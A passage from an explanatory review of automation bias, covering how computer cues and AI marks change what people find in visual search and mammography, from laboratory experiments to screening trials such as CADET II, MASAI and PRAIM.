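This failure differs from the one in the letter search. When the arrow was wrong, it pointed to a model that looked like the target, and the real target was not in the room, so the right answer was to select a plain blue block that stood for "not present". The students therefore accepted a wrong mark, an error of commission, and had no uncued target to overlook.

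Accuracy fell less with the icon, from 80% to 43%. On those searches the icon still showed the model the students had studied, which was missing from the room, and did not direct them to the look-alike. The students could also compare a suspect model with the picture instead of relying on memory. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. The arrow, the quickest and most accurate cue, was also the one students followed most readily when it was wrong. The few who rejected its choice took 41 seconds on average, compared with 11 for those who accepted it.

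Warden and colleagues also describe earlier work by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens that is closer to the problem of uncued targets. Soldiers searched for enemy targets with a headset cue that was right 85% of the time, and the cue made them less likely to notice other important threats it did not point to.

In her dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) tested both kinds of error. In the headset experiment, the real target was always present when the cue pointed to the wrong object. Across three experiments, people tended to follow wrong cues. She also included an uncued, high-priority object in about 17% of searches and told participants that finding it took precedence over finding the ordinary target.

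The evidence that cues made people miss the high-priority object was weak. In the first experiment, on a wide desktop display, people missed it slightly more often when a cue pointed to the ordinary target. The evidence was strongest for the most precise cue, a line leading straight to the ordinary target, but even that effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). When people responded to the high-priority object, they were faster if the ordinary target had a cue. Warden attributes this to the instruction to look for the important object first, and she warns that there were too few of these searches to detect a modest effect.

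## Showing the marks before or after the reader's own search

Volunteers in the letter experiments saw the circles as soon as the image appeared, and those with reliable circles searched less. If the marks came later, people would have to search the unmarked image first. Kunar (2022) notes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that the FDA already requires mammogram readers in the United States to work in this order. But few researchers had tested whether this order works better when cancers are rare.

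Kunar's group at the University of Warwick had already measured the harm of showing marks first. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), the group trained people with no medical background to find cancers pasted into real mammograms. The volunteers missed few cancers when the mark was on the cancer. When the mark was in the wrong place or absent, they missed a large proportion, more than people who never had marks. The group calls this over-reliance.

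In three of the five experiments, the volunteers searched for a range of cancerous and benign masses, and they were more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the mark. This is an error in judging rather than searching, because the volunteers had already found the mass. Kunar and Watson saw the same pattern in 2023, when volunteers more often called a cancer benign if the mark was somewhere else. They add that the pattern has appeared in some of the laboratory's experiments but not all.

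### Three ways of showing the marks

In the 2022 study, Kunar compared marks-first review with two alternatives. In marks-after review, volunteers answered before the marks appeared and again afterward. With marks on request, they answered from the unmarked image and then chose whether to check it with the software.

In Experiment 1, 20 volunteers searched mammograms with marks shown on request and with marks shown first. In Experiment 2, 20 volunteers searched with marks shown afterwards and with marks shown first. Each volunteer searched 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement, in separate sessions of about two hours. One image in ten contained a cancer. Kunar copied the cancers from four real cases and placed them so that they were easy to recognise when viewed directly.

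Of the 100 cancers in each condition, 60 had a red box around them, 20 had a box elsewhere in the breast (miscued) and 20 had no box. A box also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy images. Volunteers knew that boxes could be wrong or missing, but got no feedback on their answers.

Cancers were present in 10% of all images but in only 2.9% of those with no box (20 of 695), so volunteers had some reason to search unmarked images less. They had almost no reason to stop searching after dismissing a box, because 8.2% of the images with a box in the wrong place (20 of 245) contained a cancer, which is close to the overall rate.

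| Kind of cancer | Marks on request, compared with marks-first (Experiment 1) | Marks-after, compared with marks-first (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cued (60) | More missed (p < 0.001) | More missed, 11% against 6% (p = 0.005) |
| Miscued (20) | No significant difference (p = 0.10) | Fewer missed (p < 0.001) |
| Unmarked (20) | No significant difference (p = 0.09) | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
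| All cancers | 32% missed, against 26% | 21% missed, against 29% |

Showing the marks after the reader's own search worked best overall, without significantly more false alarms. It had a clear advantage on miscued cancers. On unmarked cancers, the data only slightly favour no difference, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

The size of the overall gain depends on what the 29% and 21% mean. If they are shares of all 100 cancers, volunteers missed about 64% of the uncued cancers with marks-first review and 36% with marks-after review. If they are unweighted averages of the miss rates for the three kinds of cancer, which the significance test compares, volunteers missed about 41% and 26% of the uncued cancers. Weighting by the number of cancers of each kind would then give a total of about 20 missed in 100 with marks-first review and 17 with marks-after review, a gain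 of about 3 points instead of 8.

Either way, marks-after review loses 5 points on cued cancers but gains more than that on uncued ones. A better detector would cue more of the cancers, and with these rates, marks-first review would find more in total once the detector marked more than roughly 75% to 85% of them. The true threshold is probably higher, because people with a more reliable detector search less for what it misses, as the letter experiment showed.

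### What people did with a late mark

Every volunteer in Experiment 2 saw every mark under both arrangements, so Kunar had expected them to find cued cancers equally often in each. Kunar offers two explanations for the extra misses when the marks came after the search. A box that appears late may be easier to ignore than one that appears with the image, and people who have just answered "no cancer" may discount evidence that they were wrong.

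Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, found that software helped radiologists make fewer errors, but that they ignored more than two thirds of its prompts. Kunar recommends that clinics show marks after the reader's own search by default, tell readers to consider every mark properly, and possibly have a third person look at cases where a mark appears after the first reading.

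The gain on miscued cancers is harder to explain. Kunar thinks that people did not search the image again after seeing a wrong mark, because they gave their second answer in about half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first. They may have assumed that the software had spotted something they had missed, and changed their answer to "cancer" without knowing where the cancer was.

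The experiment would have counted that as a success, because volunteers only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where it was. The British trial had the same weakness, since readers sometimes recalled a patient with cancer because of a harmless spot. But if trust in wrong boxes explained the whole gain, volunteers should also have reported more cancers on healthy images with a box than in marks-first review, and there was no significant difference (p = 0.64). A simpler explanation for at least part of the gain is that volunteers found some of these cancers on the bare image, before a box could draw their eyes elsewhere.

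This would also explain why the unmarked cancers showed no clear gain. An unmarked image has no box to draw the eye away, so delaying the marks removes no distraction. Marks-after review may even have added a risk for these cancers, because volunteers could change a "yes" to a "no" when the second view showed no box. The instructions for mammography software forbid this.

### Searching less because marks will follow

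Marks-after review works only if people search properly the first time. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019), Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues suspected that people might not do so because they expect the software to catch whatever they overlook. The team asked 52 people without medical training to look for clusters of calcium specks, a possible sign of breast cancer, in artificial images resembling breast tissue. The participants searched with no marks in one condition and with marks-after review in the other.

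Kunar reports eye-tracking data showing that people looked at less of the unmarked image when they knew marks would follow. This is direct evidence for the less careful first search that Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues warned of in 2009. Any resulting loss of targets was too small to detect. People found significantly more of the cued targets with the marks, and the difference for uncued targets was not significant (p = 0.38).

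The less thorough first search also affects how researchers measure a detector's benefit. Some may treat a reader's answer before the marks appear as the unaided result. If the reader has already relaxed, using that answer makes c₀ and u₀ too low and overstates the benefit of the marks. Separate sessions with no marks, like those in the British trial, avoid this problem.

Kunar argues that the 2022 results count against this objection, because people found more cancers when the marks came after their own search than when the marks came first. But Du-Crow's team compared showing the marks afterwards with showing no marks at all. People who see the marks afterwards may search less than they would unaided and still do better than people who see them from the start.

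The two tasks also differed in how much searching they required. Kunar's volunteers gave their first answer after little more than a second. In a later experiment with the artificial images, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, found that people looked at each image for about 12 seconds when they had no marks. A 12-second search can be shortened much more, so the effect may matter more in long searches of cluttered images.

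### Marks on request

In Kunar's Experiment 1, volunteers who could choose when to see the marks called them up on only 34% of images. They did so on 40% of images with a cancer and 35% of images without one, a difference that was not significant. Their overall miss rate was higher than with marks-first review, but their false-alarm rate was much lower, at 17% compared with 30%, mostly because they never saw many of the wrong marks.

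When volunteers asked for the marks, they missed about as many cancers as in marks-first review. They also raised more false alarms on healthy images wrongly marked with a box (p = 0.02).

Some of these volunteers were probably in a hurry. Kunar dropped one person who had answered most images in under a fifth of a second, then discarded 14% of the remaining answers as too fast or too slow. In Experiment 2, after a reminder to take time over each image, Kunar discarded only 1%. The low use of the marks may partly reflect boredom in a two-hour session.

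Other research had been more favourable. Kunar describes a reader study by Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, *Computer-aided detection of masses at mammography* (2013), which found that readers detected masses better when they could query the software than when it showed all its marks automatically. Cancers were common in that study, and readers saw some mammograms more than once, which tends to improve performance. The readers also used the marks sparingly, and the more experienced ones relied on them less. In a letter search by Trafton Drew's group, marks on request reduced the harm from wrong marks, but the volunteers earned points for good results, which gave them a reason to ask for help.

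In 2020, Du-Crow and colleagues tested a different way for readers to request marks. Just over 40 volunteers clicked on any spot that worried them, and the software showed any mark it had there, with a confidence score from 1 to 100. The software had marked 36 of the 40 targets in each set of 100 images and made about two false marks per image. It did not help volunteers find more targets, as they found 67.3% without it and 65.7% with it. They covered about 65% of the image either way.

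The typical volunteer clicked on only 15 of the 36 marked targets, so the software never showed its marks for most of the targets it could have pointed out. Marks help most directly by drawing attention to places a person hasn't looked at, and a mark that appears only after a click can't do that. It can only help the person judge a spot that already looks suspicious.

Volunteers followed the software closely. They called the spot a target after 93% of queries that brought up a correct mark, 71% of those that brought up a false one, and about 1% of those that brought up nothing. Most of the spots with no mark were harmless, so dismissing them was usually right, but a volunteer who noticed an uncued target and clicked on it would very probably have dismissed it too.

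Du-Crow and colleagues cite clinical studies of the same method that did find improvements. In one, radiologists' score for telling cancers from healthy cases rose from 83% to 86%. Radiologists may know better than untrained volunteers which spots to query. Du-Crow and colleagues also suggest that their volunteers were less motivated, although this should have affected both conditions equally.

### Three radiologists reading chest X-rays

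All the laboratory evidence on the order of marks comes from people without medical training. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded the eye movements of three radiologists with 11, five and one years of experience. Each read the same 180 chest X-rays with marks-first review and then, at least two weeks later, without marks. The study had no marks-after condition, so it can't show which order is better, but it does show how radiologists search with marks on the image.

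Of the X-rays, 120 showed a nodule or mass. The researchers put a box in the right place on 96 of these, put it in the wrong place on 12 and left 12 unmarked. They also put a box on 12 of the 60 healthy X-rays. The radiologists knew that the software was supposed to be right 80% of the time on both kinds of X-ray.

On the 96 cued nodules, the marks made the radiologists search more. They reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Drew's volunteers, by contrast, covered less of the image with marks on, as did mammogram readers in a study by Gommers and colleagues that Matsumoto's team cites. The order of the sessions may explain part of the difference, since all three radiologists saw the X-rays with marks first and may have read them faster the second time. The eye-tracking analysis also leaves out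 the uncued nodules, which are the ones a shortened search would cause readers to miss.

The radiologists' answers fill some of that gap. The numbers of nodules they found follow from the published percentages.

| Nodules found | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued (96), without marks | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| Cued (96), with marks | 80 | 95 | 82 |
| Uncued (24), without marks | 14 | 16 | 11 |
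| Uncued (24), with marks | 17 | 2 | 13 |
| Overall sensitivity, without marks | 67.5% | 79.2% | 60.0% |
| Overall sensitivity, with marks | 80.8% | 80.8% | 79.2% |

Radiologists 1 and 3 found more cued nodules with the marks, and no fewer uncued ones. Radiologist 2 found 16 uncued nodules without the marks but only two with them, both on unmarked X-rays. Of the 12 miscued nodules, this radiologist found eight without the marks and none with them. Overall sensitivity still rose slightly, from 79.2% to 80.8%.

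Radiologist 2 was also the quickest reader, typically spending about five seconds on a cued X-ray with marks while the others spent 13 to 15. This radiologist accepted what the software indicated on 95% of all the X-rays, and was right on only two of the 12 healthy X-rays with a wrong box, down from seven without marks. Three readers are far too few to say how common this is among radiologists, but the result fits the British trial, where a small average effect may have hidden large differences between readers.

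### Warnings and the wording of the software's advice

If the timing of the marks only partly solves the problem, a warning might help more. Kunar and Watson ran three experiments, each with 40 volunteers who saw the marks before doing their own search. Beforehand, half read that the marks were very helpful, and half read a warning.

In the first experiment, a one-sentence warning that the marks were likely to cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly made no difference. In the second, one group of volunteers read that the marks were often wrong and that they should ignore them, while the other read that the marks were accurate and that they should use them. Volunteers told to ignore the marks missed fewer miscued cancers, by 0.69 standard deviations, and raised fewer false alarms on wrongly marked healthy images, by 0.72. They did just as well as the other group on cued cancers.

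For unmarked cancers, the difference between the groups was 0.24 standard deviations and not significant. The gain on miscued cancers was only just significant (p = 0.04). Because the comparison was between a strong warning and strong encouragement, that gain may partly reflect harm from the encouragement.

Half of the images in this experiment contained a cancer. When Kunar and Watson reduced the share to 10% in the third experiment, the strong warning no longer reduced misses of any kind, but it did reduce false alarms on wrongly marked images, by 0.96 standard deviations.

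Volunteers kept using the marks even after reading an instruction to ignore them, which Kunar and Watson attribute to red boxes drawing attention involuntarily. This effect is probably why the warning did not reduce detection of cued cancers, and also why it did not remove over-reliance.

The Warwick group therefore tried replacing the box with a written message beside the mammogram, giving the software's result for the whole image, much as a drone detector flags a whole frame (Patterson and Kunar, 2024, *The message matters*). In four experiments with 36 to 39 volunteers each, they varied the wording ("Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely") and whether every image carried a message or only the suspicious ones. Each volunteer searched 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The message indicated cancer on 20 of those 30 and on 90 of the 270 healthy images.

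Volunteers over-relied on the software even when no box drew their attention. They missed more cancers when the software had not flagged the image, and the flag accounted for about 11% of the variation in misses once the other factors were set aside (a partial eta squared of 0.11). Marks capturing attention therefore can't be the only cause of over-reliance.

Volunteers missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message, with unflagged images labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", than when unflagged images carried no message (partial eta squared 0.05). The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers also widened (0.19). Since both the average and the gap grew, volunteers must have missed more of the unflagged cancers.

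The effect of the wording is less clear. Over-reliance was smaller with "Cancer Likely" than with "Cancer Present" (partial eta squared 0.06), but in one experiment volunteers with the "likely" message missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar can't explain. Missing more flagged cancers narrows the gap between the two without showing that anybody found more unflagged ones. Volunteers missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images, and Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics. None of the experiments tested people without messages, so they can't show whether even the best version beats an unaided search.

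Du-Crow and colleagues found a similar shift of effort when they showed a score from 1 to 10 below each image for how likely it was to contain a target. People spent over 10% longer on images that scored above 5, and at least 5% less time on images that scored below 4, than on the same images without a score. Overall sensitivity rose from 64.1% to 67.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Only 12 of the 40 images with a target scored below 10, too few to measure how many more targets people missed when a low score made them hurry.

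## Breast screening programmes, from prompts to AI triage

In laboratory studies, experimenters know at once when a volunteer misses a target because they put the targets into the images. In a screening programme, a cancer that readers overlook comes to light only when the woman finds a lump or returns for her next mammogram. To learn whether marks make readers worse at finding uncued cancers in real screening, researchers therefore have to wait for missed cancers to appear and then check what the software had marked.

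### Cancers that appear between screenings

These late discoveries are called interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, define them as breast cancers that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled one, after screening failed to detect them. They reveal the failures of both readers and software, because they are counted whether or not anyone noticed something on the image.

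The share of cancers that readers appear to catch depends heavily on how long the women are followed. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, traced later cancers in women screened at two British centres in 1996. The original readers had found 85 cancers. Seven more appeared within a year, and 42 in the two years after that. The readers therefore found 92% of the cancers counted over one year, but 63% of those counted over the full three years between British screenings.

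Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, so not every one is a miss. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. They sorted the mammograms into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs, and those on which the original readers should have seen the cancer. Gilbert and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which 16% to 27% of interval cancers had left a visible abnormality. Most interval cancers would therefore occur even with perfect readers, so a modest change in the number of real misses is hard to see in the interval cancer rate.

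Software tends to miss the same cancers as people. In Gilbert's data, the CAD system correctly marked 80 of the 85 cancers that readers had found in 1996, but only 16 of the 49 interval cancers. Its sensitivity was 94% for the cancers found at screening and 72% for both groups combined. Yet two of the six accuracy studies reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted only cancers found at screening.

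### Prompts in American clinics

Early reports from clinics were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review, describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and eight more after seeing the CAD marks, an increase of 19.5%. But this kind of study can only show a gain, because it treats the first reading as the unaided result, even though the radiologists made it knowing that marks would follow.

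Comparing clinics with and without CAD avoids that problem. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. The count included every cancer that appeared within a year of the mammogram. After the seven facilities adopted CAD, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and they sent about a fifth more women for biopsy. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. AuntMinnie (2008), a radiology news site, described the result as a loss of accuracy through false positives.

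*Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, a review, contrasts this with a study by Matthew Gromet that had about four times as many CAD readings. Gromet compared 118,808 mammograms read by one radiologist using CAD with 112,413 read by two radiologists. He concluded that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls.

After most American clinics had switched from film to digital images, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was nearly the same. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

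Lehman's study suggests that CAD may have done harm, because radiologists who read with it at one facility and without it at another had about half the odds of catching a cancer when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a reader who finds 87% of cancers unaided would find about 78% with CAD. However, the interval nearly reaches 1, and the two settings may have differed in other ways. Neither Fenton nor Lehman compared cued cancers with uncued ones, so their data cannot show whether missing marks caused any of the missed cancers.

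Gilbert and colleagues separated the cancers that CAD marked correctly from those it didn't when they had new readers review the 1996 mammograms. The readers looked at the films first and then at the CAD marks. They recalled 82% of the 119 correctly marked cancers and 15% of the other 193. The gap is less alarming than it looks, because the original readers, working without software, had found only five of those 193. Many of the 193 were diagnosed years later and may not have been visible in 1996.

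### One reader with CAD against two readers

British researchers also tested whether a detector could replace one of the two people who usually read each mammogram. In the Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II), Fiona Gilbert's team had the mammograms of 28,204 women read both by a pair of readers and by a single reader with CAD. The pair found 199 cancers and the single reader found 198, but the single reader recalled more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

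In CADET II, two readers and a single reader using computer-aided detection (CAD) found nearly the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*, both methods found 170 of the 227 cancers, only the two readers found another 29, and only the single reader with CAD found the remaining 28.

Marking records existed for 201 of the 227 cancers, and 25 of those 201 had no correct mark. The 25 include all the uncued cancers, whether the single reader found or missed them. AuntMinnie reports 160 cancers that the single reader recalled and 16 correctly marked ones that the reader ignored, a total of 176. The same report divides the correctly marked cancers into 117 masses, 48 groups of calcium specks and seven distortions of the breast tissue, which add up to 172. A few marked cancers of a rarer type would make up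 the difference. The 160 recalled cancers are therefore those that had a correct mark, and subtracting the 176 from 201 leaves the 25 that did not.

In the other report, 68% of the 29 cancers that only the pair found had a correct mark, so the single reader missed about nine uncued cancers. The reader therefore found roughly 16 of the 25 uncued cancers (64%) and 160 of the 176 cued ones (91%). These figures are approximate because marking records were missing for some of the 29. Both percentages are also too high because they leave out cancers that neither arrangement found, and Gilbert's 1996 data suggest that the software would have left most of those unmarked.

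The 28 cancers that only the single reader found complete the comparison. About 84% of them had a correct mark.

| Cancers that only one arrangement found | Pair of readers | Single reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | about 20 | about 24 |
| Not correctly marked | about 9 | about 4 |
| All | 29 | 28 |

In CADET II, the single reader with computer cues did slightly better than the pair on cued cancers and slightly worse on uncued ones, so the totals came out even. This matches the pattern in laboratory studies, but 13 uncued cancers are too few to rule out chance. A second person would also find extra uncued cancers even if cues did no harm, so the trial measures the effect of replacing that person with cues and does not isolate the effect of cues on the remaining reader.

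The clearest loss was on cancers that appear as distortions of the breast tissue. *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* (Yee, 2010) reports trial data on 14 such cancers, of which the pair of readers found 13 and the single reader using the software found seven. Jonathan James, who led the analysis, and his colleagues blamed the software, which looks for a dense centre that these distortions lack and marked only half of them. But the reader ignored four of the seven marked distortions, so only three of the seven misses were uncued. In this small sample, the reader did no better with a correct mark than without one.

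### MASAI: one reader for the low scores

Newer software, trained on large collections of mammograms, also sorts cases before anyone reads them. The largest randomised test is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled 105,915 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That reader also had the software's marks on suspicious findings.

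*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group, and did 44% less reading. The interval cancer results came in 2026, after a two-year follow-up, with 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported reading is not meaningfully worse than standard double reading, but it did not establish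 that AI reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, mostly because screening with AI found more cancers. Even with the comparison group's rate of interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 78%. Readers in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. More encouragingly, Lund University reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers and 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types in the AI group.

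The interval-cancer rate covers all scores, so it does not show how well single readers detected cancers with low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* allows a rough estimate, because it tested the software version from MASAI on past Norwegian mammograms. The software gave a score of 10 to 87% of screen-detected cancers, but to only 45% of interval cancers. MASAI's rule would have sent the remaining 13% of screen-detected cancers and 55% of interval cancers to one reader.

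Two readers found about 265 cancers in MASAI's comparison group, or 5.0 per 1,000 people screened, and about 34 of these would have had scores below 10. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reported 69 such cancers, including 21 that only one of the two radiologists had picked out. A single reader would have missed about half of those 21, or 15% of the 69. At that rate, a single reader would have missed about five of MASAI's 34. If low scores made readers careless enough to miss half of the 34, they would miss 17. The AI group found about 74 more cancers than the comparison group overall, so its total would look good in either case.

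### PRAIM: two readers and a "normal" label

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, an observational study at 12 German screening sites. German rules require two radiologists to read every mammogram independently, and a conference discusses any case that either of them finds suspicious. PRAIM kept this arrangement, and its viewing software, Vara MG, added a "normal" label and a "safety net".

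The label appears in the worklist beside the examinations that the software rates least suspicious, about 57% of the total. The safety net covers the 1.5% that the software rates most suspicious. If a radiologist reads one of these as unsuspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. This is marks-after review, used only when the radiologist and the software disagree.

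Two radiologists therefore still read each mammogram labelled "normal". The median reading time was 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a label nor an alert. Unremarkable mammograms take less time to read anyway, and the researchers could not time readers who worked without AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference the label caused. The viewer also had a tab that listed only normal-labelled cases for faster reading. In 59% of the examinations in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer, and the other did not see the software's results.

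After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a 17.6% higher rate with no increase in recalls. The raw counts for examinations the software labelled normal show a different pattern. The software had rated every mammogram in both groups, although readers in the control group did not use its viewer.

| Examinations that the software rated normal | AI group | Control group |
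|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 of these cancers instead of 20, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The shortfall fits the idea that the normal label made readers less careful, but the rest of the table fits it less well. Less careful readers should have sent fewer normal-labelled cases to a conference, but readers in the AI group sent just as many as those in the control group. The conferences recalled slightly more of the women in the AI group. Those women were less likely to have a biopsy, and fewer of them had cancer.

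PRAIM was also not randomised. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the viewer, and some used it for the normal-labelled examinations and then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected the main result for this habit. The raw counts include only examinations that the AI rated normal, which removes most of the problem. But a reader who noticed something odd in a labelled case might have switched viewers to look more closely, which could have put the case in the control group.

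The software rated normal only 25 of the 1,202 cancers that screening found in the control group, about 2%. That figure excludes interval cancers, so it may understate the share of all cancers that the software would rate normal. In the Norwegian study of AI scores, which used different software, the five lowest scores covered 58% of the healthy women's mammograms, about the share labelled normal in PRAIM. Those scores included 1.6% of the cancers that screening had found and 24% of the interval cancers.

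If German interval cancers follow the same pattern, screening misses most of the cancers with a "normal" rating. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* puts the German programme's detection rate at about 70%. At that rate, screening would have missed about 500 cancers in the control group in addition to the 1,202 it found, and about 125 of those missed would have a "normal" rating. Readers in the control group found 25 cancers with that rating, or about one in six. This estimate relies on results from another country's software, and many of the 125 may have been invisible at screening. PRAIM's interval cancer data are not yet published.

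### Readers given wrong advice

Programme data include few uncued cancers, so researchers have also tested readers on sets with many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from AI. The advice was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a mammogram looks. It was right for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results by radiologists' level of experience.

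| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the advice was wrong. Dratsch told Imaging Technology News (2023) that he was surprised they were affected. The table has no results for reading without advice, so part of the gap between right and wrong advice may reflect harder cases. Some of the wrong suggestions were too high, and a reader who follows one of those raises a false alarm instead of missing a cancer.

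AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar 2026 experiment with six breast radiologists and 200 examinations. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. When the software also showed a heat map of the areas behind each recommendation, radiologists followed the altered advice about half as often, 17.8% of the time. Like Dratsch's experiment, this one altered ratings for whole cases, so it does not show how readers search for a cancer that the software has not marked.

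In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later the readers read the same 60 with commercial software that marked areas and scored each from 10 to 100. The set had 40 cancers, and the software had missed 14 of them. Median sensitivity on those 14 was 71% without the software and 39% with it.

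This 32-point drop is larger than the 25-point drop on unmarked cancers in the 2004 test-set experiment. The evidence is also better in one important way, because the same people read the same cancers twice, so a difference between two groups of readers cannot explain the drop. Eye tracking also showed slightly less active search on those cancers, with fixations falling from 0.47 to 0.44 a second. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort that led readers to overlook cancers. But the change in eye movements is small compared with the 32-point drop, some of which may come from readers who saw the cancer and dismissed it.

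Part of the drop may also come from readers recalling fewer women overall in the second round. They recalled fewer of the 14 healthy cases with false marks, raising specificity from 21% to 39%. If their odds of recalling the missed cancers had fallen by the same ratio, sensitivity would have dropped to about 50% instead of 39%. Only about 11 points of the 32-point drop would then be specific to the missing marks.

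Another explanation for the rise in specificity is that the scores reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with three false marks, the highest scored at 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading without the software, compared with two when using it. A low score beside a mark may reassure readers much as the absence of a mark does.

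All ten readers were new to the software and used it second. It missed 35% of the cancers in the set, far more than they would expect in a clinic. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that test sets with many cancers may make readers more vigilant, so the study's effects should not be used to estimate rates in routine screening.

### How a rising total can hide a loss

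Taib's result and MASAI's can both be true. With a detector that marks 90% of cancers, a one-point gain in detection of cued cancers offsets a nine-point loss on uncued ones, as the first section showed. A gain of 3.6 points on cued cancers would therefore make up for a 32-point fall on uncued ones like the one in Taib's experiment.

PRAIM's counts are even more lopsided. The "normal" label may have led radiologists in the AI group to miss about 16 cancers. Radiologists also accepted 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That is probably too strong, since the other radiologist might have found some of them, but the gain was still much larger than the possible loss. When the researchers recalculated the results as if nobody had read the normal-labelled mammograms,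 detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group.

A screening programme can reasonably accept such a trade-off if it finds more cancers overall, but the trade-off may get worse without anyone noticing, as it did for the film readers in 2004. Eisemann's team used AI models that changed three times during the study. A 2026 British evaluation of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that mammograms at new sites differed enough that the software needed a new threshold. In an editorial on Taib's study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna recommends that each clinic regularly test its software on a separate set of representative cases.

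PRAIM's follow-up could measure the loss in real screening. The software also rated the control group's mammograms, so researchers can compare interval cancers among women it rated normal in the two groups. If the label makes readers miss cancers they would otherwise see, the AI group should have more interval cancers among these women, even if its total number of interval cancers is no higher.

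## Airport screeners and alarms on the wrong part of the bag

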